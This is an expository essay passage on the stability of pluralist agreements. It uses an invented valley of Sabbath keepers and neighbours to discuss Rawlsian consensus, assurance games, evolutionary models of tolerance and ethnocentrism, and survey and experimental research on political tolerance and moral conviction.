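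Rossi raises a different objection, about legitimacy. Some liberals hold that political power is legitimate only if the people under it could freely consent to it, and they hope that a modus vivendi would count as a more realistic form of consent. Rossi argues that it can't, because consent matters to these liberals only as part of seeing people as free and equal, and unrestricted bargaining gives up that commitment. If the odds turned against the neighbours in the valley, they might agree to sign away three quarters of their land, but mostly because they were weak.

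Ferrara would keep the truce as one part of a larger agreement. He thinks one society can contain citizens who accept all its basic rules on principle, citizens who accept some on principle and others from prudence, and citizens who accept all of them from prudence. Rawls's readers usually imagine instead that a whole society moves from conflict to truce and then to consensus.

This mixture can survive a change in power even if many people on the stronger side want to end the agreement. Suppose eighty of the valley's hundred adults are keepers, and forty of them accept separate calendars on principle. Together with the twenty neighbours, those forty outvote the other keepers by sixty to forty. The preacher would have to win over eleven of the tolerant forty to get a majority.

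### People with no system

Many of those forty would probably have no theory behind their tolerance. Rawls expected that most citizens, in existing democracies and in his ideal society, would hold several values without a principle that ranks them. Mittiga asks whether such people would support principles of justice strongly enough.

Mittiga imagines a man called Lawrence, who has different values as a father, a citizen and a religious believer. In public debate, Lawrence gives reasons that all citizens can share. In religious matters, he follows piety or compassion. If the roles conflict, he has no complete doctrine to settle the matter, so he weighs the considerations case by case. Rawls hoped that political values would normally outweigh other values, but Mittiga finds little support for this hope beyond the assertion that political values are very great.

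A believer with a complete doctrine can support a fair constitution both because it is fair and because his faith tells him it is right. Lawrence has only the first reason. He accepts the constitution because he sees the good it does and notices no conflict with his other values. That may not be enough when keeping to it requires sacrifice.

Mittiga also thinks that Rawls's account of moral development fits Lawrence badly. In *A Theory of Justice*, children first obey their parents, then try to meet the expectations of their associates, and finally come to value justice for itself. Along the way, they meet people whom they admire and want to resemble. In Rawls's later work, the desire to be just depends more on understanding a political ideal and less on the appeal of an admired person. Mittiga doubts that this theory clearly applies to people like Lawrence, but he thinks that people with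 one of the two types of unsystematic view he distinguishes could acquire the motivation Rawls needs, at least under favourable conditions.

Rawls thought the looseness of most people's beliefs was an advantage. Citizens who come to value a fair constitution may adjust their religion if they later find that the two conflict. Mittiga replies that they may instead adjust their political values to fit their religion, which he calls reverse slippage. For example, a farmer who has always thought it decent to leave the neighbours alone might start going to the preacher's meetings for the singing. Three years later he might vote for the compulsory Sabbath without ever having decided that he was wrong about separate calendars. If enough people change like this, even a just society may need coercion to keep them in line, and Rawls had wanted to show that it could do without. Mittiga's argument gives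 no reason to think that people slip towards intolerance more often than away from it, but Rawls needed a reason to expect that they would usually move towards tolerance.

### Counting on the others

The forty tolerant keepers could also fail because each of them expects the others to give in. Speaking against the preacher helps save the agreement if others do it too, but a keeper who speaks alone loses the vote and her friends. She needs assurance, meaning justified confidence that enough others will also keep to the agreement. Rawls expected even fair-minded people to need it.

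*In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin, 2023) presents the problem as a game between two people who each have a sense of justice. The table shows what the first person gets.

| | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She complies | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 2 | 1 |

In a larger group, let q be the share of the others she expects to comply. Complying is worth 3q on average, and defecting is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Complying is at least as good as defecting when 3q is at least 1 + q, which means she expects at least half of the others to comply.

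Two of these numbers reflect the sense of justice. Someone without it would get 3 for defecting on a complier and only 2 for joint compliance, so he would defect whatever he expected others to do. If everyone were like him, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting although all would be better off if nobody did. Moral endorsement turns this into a game with two stable outcomes, everyone complying and everyone defecting, and good intentions alone don't decide which one people reach.

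Each person must not only be willing to comply but also believe that the others will. Whether they will depends on whether they believe she will, which depends on what they think she believes about them. Full assurance would require common knowledge that people support the agreement, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### Shared reasons or one's own

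Rawls thought that citizens could assure one another of their support for the constitution by the way they argue about politics. He wanted judges, officials and candidates to defend decisions on basic questions with public reasons, which all citizens can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. In Hédoin's reconstruction, people who hear such reasons learn that others support the constitution on shared grounds, and because they learn this in public, it becomes common knowledge. Paul Weithman, who wrote *Why Political Liberalism?*, also accepts that public reason needs common knowledge to provide this assurance. In the valley, a judge who orders the mill to stop during prayers might argue that everyone is entitled to some quiet, without citing God's commandment.

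Several critics answer that this is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by saying it. In the game, each player does better if the other complies, whatever she plans to do herself. A player who complies gets 3 if the other also complies and 0 if the other defects. A player who defects gets 2 if the other complies and 1 if the other also defects. A council member who intends to break the agreement therefore has as much reason to talk about fairness as one who intends to keep it, so listeners can't use such talk to tell them apart. The objection assumes that speakers lose nothing by talking and that nobody can check their intentions.

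It is weaker if the listeners already know the speaker has a sense of justice. Once they believe her and comply, her payoff is 3 if she keeps her word and 2 if she breaks it, so she has no reason to deceive them. It is strongest when people doubt each other's sense of justice, as the neighbours surely would just after the keepers became the majority.

Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich, two of these critics, argue in *When Public Reason Fails Us* (2016) that citizens should instead be free to support shared rules with their own religious or moral reasons, and that diversity then strengthens stability. Philosophers call this a convergence account, because different reasons lead to the same rule. Such reasons might be more convincing than talk of fairness, and the paper's subtitle compares giving them to a blood oath. A keeper who planned to close the mill would be unlikely to tell his own congregation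 that God forbids forced rest, because saying so risks his standing there.

But the neighbours would have to know the keepers' scripture well enough to tell a serious argument from an excuse. The philosopher Hun Chung also argues formally against Kogelmann and Stich. As Hédoin summarises the argument, to the extent that diversity promotes extremist views, it doesn't strengthen stability. Hédoin doubts that people who share a rule but no reasons for it can achieve much more than a modus vivendi.

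Kogelmann raised another difficulty in a separate paper. Public reasons sometimes support several answers, or none. Everyone in the valley may accept that the dam should serve both banks fairly, but fairness could mean equal water for each family or equal water for each field. People can then choose whichever public reason suits their interests, so listeners can't tell from the choice whether the speaker is sincere.

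### Mistakes

John Thrasher and Kevin Vallier (2015) argue in *The Fragility of Consensus* that assurance is also vulnerable to noise. When people mostly deal with strangers and can't easily tell a mistake from a betrayal, they may think a few accidental breaches are deliberate and defect in response, until hardly anyone complies.

The collapse can be sudden if people differ in how much assurance they need, as in this invented case:

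- Twenty of the valley's hundred adults comply whatever happens.
- Fifty comply if at least 75 people did so the week before.
- Thirty comply only if at least 90 did.

If all hundred people comply one week, they all comply the next. If ten forget, everyone still complies the following week. If eleven forget, only 89 have complied, so the thirty most cautious people stop. That leaves 70, and a week later the fifty stop too. The remaining twenty continue, but the others won't resume without some change from outside the valley.

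According to Hédoin, Thrasher and Vallier think social norms and institutions can help people to coordinate. With such a norm, nobody has to guess what the others expect. But Thrasher and Vallier say their model assumes the kind of stability Rawls wanted is already in place, so it can't explain where that stability comes from.

### When almost everyone is reasonable

In 2019, Chung proved a result about games in which some people are unreasonable and defect whatever others do, and the rest can't be certain whom they are dealing with. In Hédoin's summary, however small the unreasonable fraction is, one can construct such a game in which the only equilibrium is for both people to defect.

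Hédoin likens the result to the economist Ariel Rubinstein's "electronic mail game", which is easier to follow with messengers instead of email. Suppose that one keeper in a hundred is unreasonable. A reasonable keeper sends a messenger to tell a neighbour that she will comply. The neighbour sends one back to confirm that he has heard, she sends another to confirm that she has heard him, and so on until a messenger gets lost, which happens to one in a hundred.

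1. If the neighbour hears nothing, either the keeper is unreasonable (a chance of 1 percent) or she is reasonable and her messenger got lost (0.99 percent). The first is slightly more likely. His confidence that she will comply is just under a half, so he defects.
2. If the keeper gets no reply, either her messenger got lost (1 percent) or his did (0.99 percent). Again the first is slightly more likely. In that case he has heard nothing and will defect, so she defects too.
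3. If the neighbour gets her message but no answer to his reply, he reasons in the same way about her, and so on along the chain.

Both of them defect even if twenty messages have arrived. By then each knows that the other is reasonable, and each knows that the other knows it, but the agreement still fails because they don't have common knowledge.

The theorem shows only that such a game exists for every fraction of unreasonable people. Other games with the same fraction turn out well. For example, if people know only that one person in a hundred is unreasonable, and they expect the other ninety-nine to comply, complying is worth 2.97 and defecting 1.99. The agreement collapses in the messenger example partly because complying alone is worth 0, so people need a confidence of at least one half that others will comply. If complying alone were worth 0.5, a confidence of one third would be enough,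 and the neighbour who heard nothing could still comply. A court that compensated people who kept the agreement when others broke it would make this kind of collapse less likely.

Hédoin thinks that people often reach common knowledge more simply, through membership of a community. Suppose an official makes an announcement in an assembly. A member who hears it assumes that the other members heard it too and drew the same conclusion, because people in this community reason alike about such things. She also assumes that they assume the same about her. Nobody has to send messengers. Within such a community, everyone takes the official's words as a sign that everyone will comply, so the words aren't cheap talk.

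Hédoin says this is only a partial solution. It doesn't deal with mistakes or the manipulation of public reasons, and a diverse society may have too little in common for it to work. He finds it more plausible among members of a parliament than across a nation, and he mentions Belgium, where a weak national identity causes such difficulties. The keepers and the neighbours might be in a similar position, since they share little besides a bridge and a council.

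The keepers share a scripture and a prayer house, though. Once they are the majority, the agreement depends mostly on whether the tolerant keepers can count on each other, and among themselves a religious argument is as public as any other. The neighbours also need assurance, or they may attack before their odds get worse, but an argument from someone else's scripture won't reassure them much. So an elder who wants to save the agreement may have to defend it from scripture in the prayer house and on grounds of fairness in the council.

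## Whether tolerance is an evolved human motive

The elder's job would be easier if people were born with some wish to let others live as they like, because he could appeal to that as well as to scripture and fairness. People who say that tolerance isn't built into human nature may mean any of several things:

- No drive: humans have no such inborn wish.
- A weak drive: humans have such a wish, but it usually loses to rival motives, such as loyalty to their own group or anger at wrongdoing.
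- Only a capacity: humans are born without the wish but can acquire it, much as they acquire a language.

Even a weak drive to tolerate others should appear in small children and in societies that have no doctrine of toleration. People should also be willing to give something up to leave others alone, at least when no rival motive is at work. If people have only a capacity for tolerance, it should vary with custom, and the same person may live in peace with one group and raid another. Most of the research is about how people treat strangers, so it applies only indirectly to the valley, where the keepers know their neighbours well and object to what they do.

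### Favouring one's own group

Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little people need to have in common before they favour one another. He and his colleagues showed abstract paintings to Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15. They told each boy that he was in the group that preferred Paul Klee or the group that preferred Wassily Kandinsky, but they assigned the boys at random. Each boy then divided money between two others, whom he knew only by number and group. He could not give any to himself.

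In one set of choices, each boy awarded points to a member of his own group and a member of the other. The options ran from 7 points for his own group's member and 1 for the other, through 13 each, to 19 for his own group's member and 25 for the other. A boy who cared only about his own group's earnings would have chosen 19 and 25. But the boys leaned towards 7 and 1, where their own group got less money but more than the other group. Psychologists call such groups minimal because the members have only a label in common.

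The boys grouped by a supposed taste for Klee could not simply leave the other group alone, because every choice gave something to both groups. Their choices are therefore weaker evidence that a quarrel about God's commandments would make people treat each other much worse. In *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, Imada and Mifune review experiments that let people leave the other group alone. In one game, two players could each attack first or do nothing until the end. Players in minimal groups were no more likely to attack someone from the other group than someone from their own, and they didn't expect outsiders to attack them. In another game, people could keep their money, spend it to help their own group, or spend it to help their own group and harm the other. They strongly preferred to help their own group without harming the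 other.

The results sometimes differed when the groups were real nations. Japanese and Chinese players attacked each other and Americans more readily than they attacked their compatriots, but American players showed no such tendency. This suggests that hostility depends on what people believe about particular groups, not on group membership alone.

Tolerating people means leaving them alone despite disapproving of something they do, so a player who never thinks about the outsiders isn't tolerating them. The games are evidence against an inborn urge to attack outsiders, but they don't test tolerance, because the players had no reason to disapprove of anything the outsiders did.

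In 2006, Ross Hammond and the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a computer simulation of how favouritism might have evolved. It takes place on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, each with room for one agent. An agent has one of four colours and two inherited habits: it either helps neighbours of its own colour or doesn't, and it either helps neighbours of other colours or doesn't. Each round has four steps:

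1. A new agent with random traits arrives on an empty square.
2. Every agent starts with a 12 percent chance of having a child. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
3. Agents reproduce with the resulting probabilities if a square next to them is empty. Children inherit their parent's traits, apart from rare mutations.
4. Each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying.

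After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of the agents were ethnocentric, meaning they helped only agents of their own colour. Without selection, the figure would be about a quarter, because there are four possible combinations of habits.

An example at the border between two colours shows why. Suppose an agent that helps everyone has two neighbours of its own colour that do the same and two ethnocentric neighbours of another colour. It gives help four times and receives it twice, so its chance of having a child is 12 − 4 + 6 = 14 percent. An ethnocentric agent across the border, with two ethnocentric neighbours of its own colour and two neighbours of the other colour that help everyone, gives help twice and receives it four times. Its chance is 12 − 2 + 12 = 22 percent, so its descendants tend to spread.

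Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, find the simulation compelling and think it suggests that ethnocentrism may have evolved biologically. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model adds little to our understanding of ethnocentrism. One reason for doubt is that children in the model appear next to their parents and nearly always share their colour. Neighbours of the same colour are therefore often relatives, so the agents may only be favouring their kin.

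The more important point for the valley is that agents in the simulation can withhold help from a neighbour but cannot attack anyone or tell anyone how to live. A keeper who helped other keepers bring in their hay and let the neighbours manage on their own would be ethnocentric in this sense, but he would still be keeping to the agreement.

### Generosity at home and war abroad

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated groups that do fight. Each person inherits two traits, being either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists benefit their group at a loss to themselves, and parochial people are hostile to other groups. The simulation has 20 groups, each with 26 people per generation. Choi and Bowles chose the numbers to resemble life among early humans before about 7,000 years ago.

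Within a group, altruism and hostility to outsiders both put a person at a disadvantage. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that the whole group shares, so he gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, or about 0.022 in total if 85 percent of that group is tolerant. Parochial people gain nothing from such meetings.

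The chance that a meeting between two groups turns hostile is 1 minus the product of their shares of tolerant members. If nine tenths of each group are tolerant, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, and if half are, it is 75 percent. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight, because the rest are either friendly to outsiders or unwilling to die for their group.

A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war when one side has many more fighters. If fighters make up 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, the chance of war is 20 percent. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, half of the losing side's survivors also die, and the winners' offspring take their places.

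The two traits could spread only together. Over very long runs, the population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists, and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, these figures were 4 percent and 24 percent, and most people were tolerant but not altruistic. The population could move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

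Choi and Bowles conclude that humans could have become both warlike and altruistic in this way. They add that they have no evidence for the genes they assumed, and that teaching and other experience can redirect or even override hostility to outsiders. The population in their model could also settle into peace, so the model gives no general reason to think that evolution favoured hostility over tolerance. But tolerance in the model is only a readiness to benefit from dealing with outsiders, so a beekeeper who was tolerant in this sense could sell honey across the river every week and still want to ban Sabbath ploughing there.

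### Paying to punish

The keepers' wish to stop the ploughing looks more like anger at wrongdoing than hatred of strangers, and people will pay to act on such anger even when the wrong doesn't affect them. In an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, one player had 100 points and could share them with a second player, who had none. A third player watched and could spend some of her own 50 points to punish the first player, who lost 3 points for each one she spent. She gained nothing by punishing. Almost two thirds of the third players punished unfair sharing, and they punished more when the first player gave less.

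This is called third-party punishment, and group loyalty affects it. Choi and Bowles describe a similar experiment in Papua New Guinea. When someone was ungenerous to a member of the punisher's own language group, the punisher was significantly harsher if the offender came from another group.

A motive like this works against pluralism if people apply it to every norm they believe in. Someone who will pay to punish a stingy stranger might also pay to stop a neighbour from ploughing on the Sabbath. But in these experiments the offence left another player with less money, so we can't tell from them whether people would pay as readily to punish an act with no obvious victim. A Sabbath keeper who believes that God punishes whole valleys for ploughing on the Sabbath does think it harms many other people.

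Punishment can also protect a truce. Glowacki (2022), in *The Evolution of Peace*, cites a case among the Daasanach of southwest Ethiopia, where about 150 young men planned a raid and the other age groups beat them with sticks until the men dropped the plan. If the keepers came to regard separate calendars as a norm, they might get angry at a keeper who crossed the river to break a plough.

### Peace between groups

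Glowacki (2024) argues in *The evolution of peace* that humans evolved to tolerate outsiders and to cooperate with people who aren't their relatives, but did not evolve an innate capacity for peace. By peace he means lasting, mostly harmonious relations between groups, where the harmony doesn't depend on threats. Peace requires a psychological capacity for tolerance, but that capacity is not enough, because a few people can start a war that involves everyone.

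In small societies without rulers, raiders usually attack by surprise and seldom get hurt. They often gain status or plunder, but the victims may take revenge on any member of the raiders' group. An individual can therefore gain from raiding even though the group would be better off if nobody did it. Glowacki thinks people could control raiding only once they had norms and institutions strong enough to restrain raiders and settle conflicts, which he dates to roughly the last 100,000 years.

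The existence of societies without wars is poor evidence of inborn tolerance. Scholars often cite the Semai of Malaysia as a peaceful people, but their farming neighbours, the Malays, are much stronger. One Semai man told an anthropologist that the Semai would drive the Malays off their land if they had weapons. The Semai seem to keep the peace as the weaker side of a modus vivendi.

The best evidence for some evolved tolerance comes from comparisons with other apes. In *The evolution of intergroup tolerance in non-human primates and humans* (2019), Pisor and Surbeck identify three benefits that could have favoured it: easier transfer between groups, more mates and better access to food. They suggest that humans came to rely on tolerance more because the resources they lived on varied so much from place to place and over time. For example, a band whose waterhole had dried up would have needed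 friends who had another. In an earlier version, *Tolerance in Intergroup Encounters* (2017), Pisor and Surbeck called the need for distant resources a candidate explanation and asked for more data on some of the great apes.

Ape behaviour is also flexible. Bonobos often groom and mate with members of other groups and sometimes share food with them. Yet of 92 encounters between groups at one reserve, 34 percent included physical aggression and 15 percent left at least one bonobo injured. Liran Samuni and two colleagues replied to Glowacki that bonobos don't seem to be more aggressive between groups than within them. In another reply, Bonaventura Majolo pointed out that explaining a behaviour by evolution usually means that animals tend to behave that way in certain conditions, and rarely that the behaviour is fixed or that they always display it.

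The conditions seem to matter a great deal among the Turkana, a people of more than a million herders in northwest Kenya. Sarah Mathew and Matthew Zefferman describe them in a third commentary. The 18 Turkana territorial groups intermarry, trade and often negotiate over grazing. Members of different groups settle most conflicts without violence, although guns are everywhere. But in the area where Mathew and Zefferman work, combat with non-Turkana peoples causes about half of the deaths of adult men.

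Mathew and Zefferman conclude that humans have a "norm psychology", a tendency to recognise and adopt the norms of their local group, rather than a psychology for war or for peace. They also question the private rewards in Glowacki's account, because warriors gain status only where norms honour them. An example in the 2022 version supports this point. A man from the Kara people of Ethiopia set out with friends to avenge his wife and killed seven people. Because he had not touched the bodies or brought anything back, others taunted him that he was not a true killer, and he then killed two more people.

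The Turkana fit the claim that people have only a capacity for tolerance, since the same men keep the peace with some groups and fight others. According to Mathew and Zefferman, herders in the region have norms that favour helping culturally similar groups and raiding dissimilar ones. Pluralism would need a norm that works across cultural differences.

### Owners and bullies

Pluralism might also draw on motives other than tolerance, such as respect for ownership. In an experiment by Federico Rossano, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2011), young children watched someone try to throw an object away. Two- and three-year-olds both protested if the object was their own, but only the three-year-olds protested more when it belonged to a third person than when it belonged to the person throwing it away. This doesn't prove that respect for ownership is innate, because children of that age have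 already had time to learn some rules, but it does show that it appears early. A Sabbath keeper who respects ownership may feel that what happens in a neighbour's field is the neighbour's business. He may also object that the Sabbath belongs to God, whoever owns the field.

Another possible motive is dislike of being ruled. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed 48 small societies in 1993 and argued that their members had deliberately made them egalitarian. When someone tried to dominate the others, they might mock, disobey, desert or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates anyone who tries to rule it. He later traced it to a resentment of subordination that humans share with other apes.

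This resentment would make a compulsory Sabbath hard to impose, since even neighbours who didn't much care about working that day might resist an order to rest. It wouldn't stop the Sabbath keepers from trying, because people who hate taking orders can still enjoy giving them. Resentment helps pluralism most when each side is strong enough to resist the other. It might also help if the keepers came to see their own demand as the kind of bullying they would resent.

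### Learning from people one admires

Even if people have only a capacity to learn tolerance, human nature may still strongly influence whether they learn it. In an online debate about human morality, one participant argued that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they especially adopt the habits and preferences of people they see as high-status. The participant also thought that every movement or ideology draws on innate forces such as compassion, spite or righteous indignation. *Evolution, culture, and the possibility of peace* (2024), another reply to Glowacki, likewise describes human nature as having evolved to use culture, and calls peace a cultural achievement.

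On this view, a keeper's son might learn tolerance much as he learns the songs in the prayer house, because he wants to be like the people who sing them. If an elder he admires greets the neighbours on his way to prayers and says nothing about their ploughs, the boy may come to think that decent people behave this way. He has to learn that principle but not the wish to be like someone he admires, and the same wish could lead him to follow the preacher.

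The evidence so far fits a capacity for tolerance better than a drive towards it, because people's behaviour towards outsiders varies so much with what they have learned. It doesn't rule out a weak drive, because hardly any of these studies gave people a chance to tolerate conduct they thought wrong, which is where such a drive would have to appear. Experiments on moral conviction come closer to doing so.

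The difference would matter to the elder. If his grandchildren are born with even a weak wish to leave the neighbours alone, someone can appeal to that wish after a generation of bad teaching. If they are born only with the ability to learn tolerance, it could disappear from the valley once the people they admire stop practising it.

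## What people do when a fair procedure goes against their convictions

If people have to learn tolerance, it matters how much of it they keep when it requires them to give something up. Most keepers would probably tell a visitor that a fair vote should settle disputes, but they may be picturing votes they win. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked people whether they would apply their principles to groups they despise, and have surveyed people before and after court rulings on issues they care about.

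### Accepting a principle and applying it

Many political theorists of the 1950s assumed that a democracy needs near-unanimous agreement on its basic principles. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), Prothro and Grigg checked whether Americans agreed on these principles. They interviewed a random one percent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Each person heard five general statements, for example that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with each one.

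The interviewers also read out ten statements that applied these principles to particular cases, and agreement did not reach 90 percent on any of them. Voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity on six, including whether a Communist could make a speech in the city and whether someone could speak against churches and religion. Nearly everyone had said that all citizens should have an equal chance to influence policy, but most also thought that only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects. The most educated voters gave the most democratic answers to every question, but 75.8 percent of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee still wanted to limit that referendum to taxpayers.

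Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, doubts that the survey was sound in either theory or method. There is room for doubt about the referendum, since a voter might think that people who pay for a project have a special claim to decide on it, and that "equal chance" was never meant to rule this out. This defence is weaker for the speeches, because someone who would silence a critic of religion can't easily believe that minorities should be free to seek support for their opinions.

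People's actions also differed from what they told the interviewers. In Tallahassee, 42.0 percent said that a black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A few months earlier, a black candidate had campaigned actively for the office, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg suggest that democracy depends partly on apathy, because the people with the least democratic opinions are usually the least likely to act on them. They add that local leaders might have stirred these people to act, as happened in Little Rock, Arkansas, over school desegregation.

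### Rights for the group people like least

In 1954, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked Americans whether communists, atheists and socialists should be free to speak, teach and publish. When researchers repeated such questions in the 1970s, people were more willing to allow these freedoms, and some researchers concluded that Americans had become more tolerant.

In *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (1979), Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus argued that people can tolerate only what they oppose. Someone who has stopped worrying about communists, for example, doesn't need tolerance to let one speak. The researchers therefore let respondents name the group they most strongly opposed, whatever its politics, and then asked whether its members should have various rights. Measured this way, tolerance had changed little between the 1950s and the 1970s.

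An invented example shows how the older method could mislead. Suppose that at both dates everyone would let a group speak if they didn't hate it, and half of the people who hated it would let it speak anyway. In the 1950s, 80 people out of 100 hate communists, so 40 of them and the 20 others would let a communist speak, which makes 60. By the 1970s, only 30 hate communists, and the rest hate other groups. Now 15 of the 30 and the 70 others would let a communist speak, which makes 85. The survey shows a rise of 25 points, though people are no more willing to let a group they hate speak.

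Fixed lists also distort comparisons between people. *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* notes that liberals consistently appeared more tolerant than conservatives when surveys asked about atheists, communists and socialists, but conservatives were more tolerant of groups on the right. Similarly, a survey in the valley that asked only about ploughing would make the neighbours look like the most tolerant people in the district.

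Sullivan and colleagues took some comfort in the fact that people hate different groups. They called this pluralistic intolerance and argued that it keeps any one group from facing a united majority. But *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986) reports that people who support repressing left-wing groups also support repressing right-wing ones. A government that wanted to silence one group might therefore find support among people who had named another as the group they disliked most.

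### Convictions about right and wrong

Some of the keepers are fond of the neighbours and still think Sabbath ploughing is wrong, so their problem is not quite dislike of a group. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on attitudes of this kind. A person holds an attitude with moral conviction when she sees it as reflecting her core beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers measure this by asking people how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

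People can care a great deal about an issue without holding a moral conviction about it. A farmer, for example, may care about the height of the dam only because it affects profits. Moral convictions also differ from conventions. Americans think driving on the left is wrong at home but acceptable in Britain, whereas they tend to regard their moral convictions as true everywhere. Across 21 issues, including gun control and immigration, people with stronger moral convictions tended to see their position as more objectively true (a correlation of 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and as applying more to all times and cultures (0.44).

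In *Moral Conviction*, a set of four studies from 2005, Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis tested how such convictions affect relations between people. In the surveys, people with stronger moral convictions about an issue wanted more distance from anyone who disagreed, both as a friend and as the owner of a shop they used. In a laboratory, people with stronger moral convictions sat farther away from someone who disagreed. All these results held after accounting for how extreme, important and certain people's attitudes were.

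The last of the four studies comes closest to requiring a meta-level agreement. According to an earlier grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, the plan was for college students to meet in small groups whose members either agreed or disagreed about an issue. Each group would try to agree on a fair procedure for deciding the issue, without having to settle it. Groups that disagreed about something they saw in moral terms showed less goodwill and cooperation, and had more trouble finding a procedure, than groups that disagreed about other things.

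This suggests that people who disagree about values can't always agree on rules instead. A plausible explanation is that people choose procedures by guessing who will win under them. A keeper who knows that the neighbours have more votes can see that agreeing to vote means agreeing to plough. However, the students lost nothing by failing to agree, whereas the keepers and the neighbours would have to consider that failure might lead to armed conflict.

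Other groups have done better with moral questions. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) reports two large experiments in which small groups discussed how acceptable some controversial actions were and tried to agree on a joint rating. Many succeeded, apparently because members with moderate views and high confidence acted as mediators. The two results are compatible, because a joint rating binds nobody. A participant could concede a point or two for the sake of the group and keep her convictions, whereas a procedure for deciding an issue might one day produce a law.

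### A ruling from the Supreme Court

In *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), Skitka, Bauman and Lytle surveyed Americans before and after a Supreme Court ruling on assisted suicide. Oregon voters had twice approved a law that let doctors help terminally ill patients die. The US attorney general tried to use federal rules on controlled drugs to stop the doctors, and the Court sided with the state in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). Before the ruling, the researchers asked people how legitimate they thought the Court was and how strong their moral convictions about assisted suicide were. Afterward, they asked whether people thought the ruling was fair and whether they accepted it.

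Skitka and colleagues report in the review that moral conviction predicted people's answers better than their earlier opinion of the Court did. People with strong convictions against assisted suicide thought the decision unfair and not binding, and those with strong convictions in favor thought it fair and binding, regardless of how legitimate they had considered the Court. People's convictions also predicted how their view of the Court's legitimacy changed after the ruling.

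This result is more worrying for pluralism because the Court let Oregon keep its law permitting assisted suicide and let other states keep their bans. The ruling didn't change the law where opponents outside Oregon lived, so part of their objection was probably an external preference. Hanson and colleagues later found a similar pattern after the Court struck down state bans on same-sex marriage, a ruling that did impose one rule on every state.

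In another survey about the case, Wisneski and colleagues (2009) asked 727 American adults how much they trusted the Court to decide about assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions trusted it less, but more religious people trusted it more. A devout keeper might therefore accept a judge's ruling about the mill more readily than a secular neighbour who regards every restriction on work as tyranny.

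Surveys like these leave some doubt about causes, since nobody can assign people their convictions at random. Experiments can at least vary the procedure. In one that Skitka and colleagues describe, participants learned that a group would divide a donation to a charity that either shared or opposed their position on abortion. The researchers gave some participants a say in the decision and others none. Participants thought it fairer to have a say. But if they held their position on abortion with strong moral conviction, whether they thought the choice of charity was fair depended only on the charity's aims, not on whether they had a say.

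In another experiment, half the participants read that a criminal defendant had received a fair trial and a death sentence, and half read that vigilantes had killed him before the trial. When the evidence left his guilt unclear, participants thought his death was fairer after a trial. When they felt sure he was guilty, they thought his death was about equally fair either way, and when they felt sure he was innocent, they thought it was about equally unfair. The last result is easy to defend, since a fair trial doesn't make it fair to execute an innocent man. It is harder to defend people's willingness to accept the lynching of a man they feel sure is guilty, because the people who form a mob usually feel sure of his guilt too.

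Anger about a ruling can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with it. In *Moral Spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler had participants read about legal decisions that supported their moral convictions, violated them or had no bearing on them. They then gave participants a questionnaire and a pen and asked for both back. Participants were more likely to keep the pen after a decision that violated their convictions than after one that supported them. Keeping a pen is far less serious than armed resistance, but the study measured people's behaviour, not just their answers to a survey.

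Given these findings, apathy is also a poor protection. Combining 21 data sets with 39,085 cases, Skitka and two colleagues found that people with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote and campaign. The effect was equally strong on the left and the right. People who feel a duty to ban ploughing will therefore probably go to the meeting, while those who would only vaguely like a ban may stay at home, as most of Tallahassee did.

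### Undemocratic candidates from one's own party

A voter can also have to choose between a fair procedure and the policies she wants. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik had about 1,700 Americans choose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates varied in party, policies and background, and some took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings or prosecuting critical journalists.

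Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share on average, but that average included unusual contests, such as those between two candidates from the same party. In contests with the combinations of party and policy usual in real elections, the loss was about 3.5 percent, so a candidate who would otherwise have won 55 percent of the vote would still win. Graham and Svolik also found that voters with stronger partisanship or more extreme policy views were less willing to punish such candidates.

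The other voters may still care about democracy. To punish their candidate, they had to support someone whose policies they disliked, and many were unwilling to do that. A keeper who disapproves of stuffing the ballot box may still vote for a candidate who does it if the only alternative would keep the mill running during prayers.

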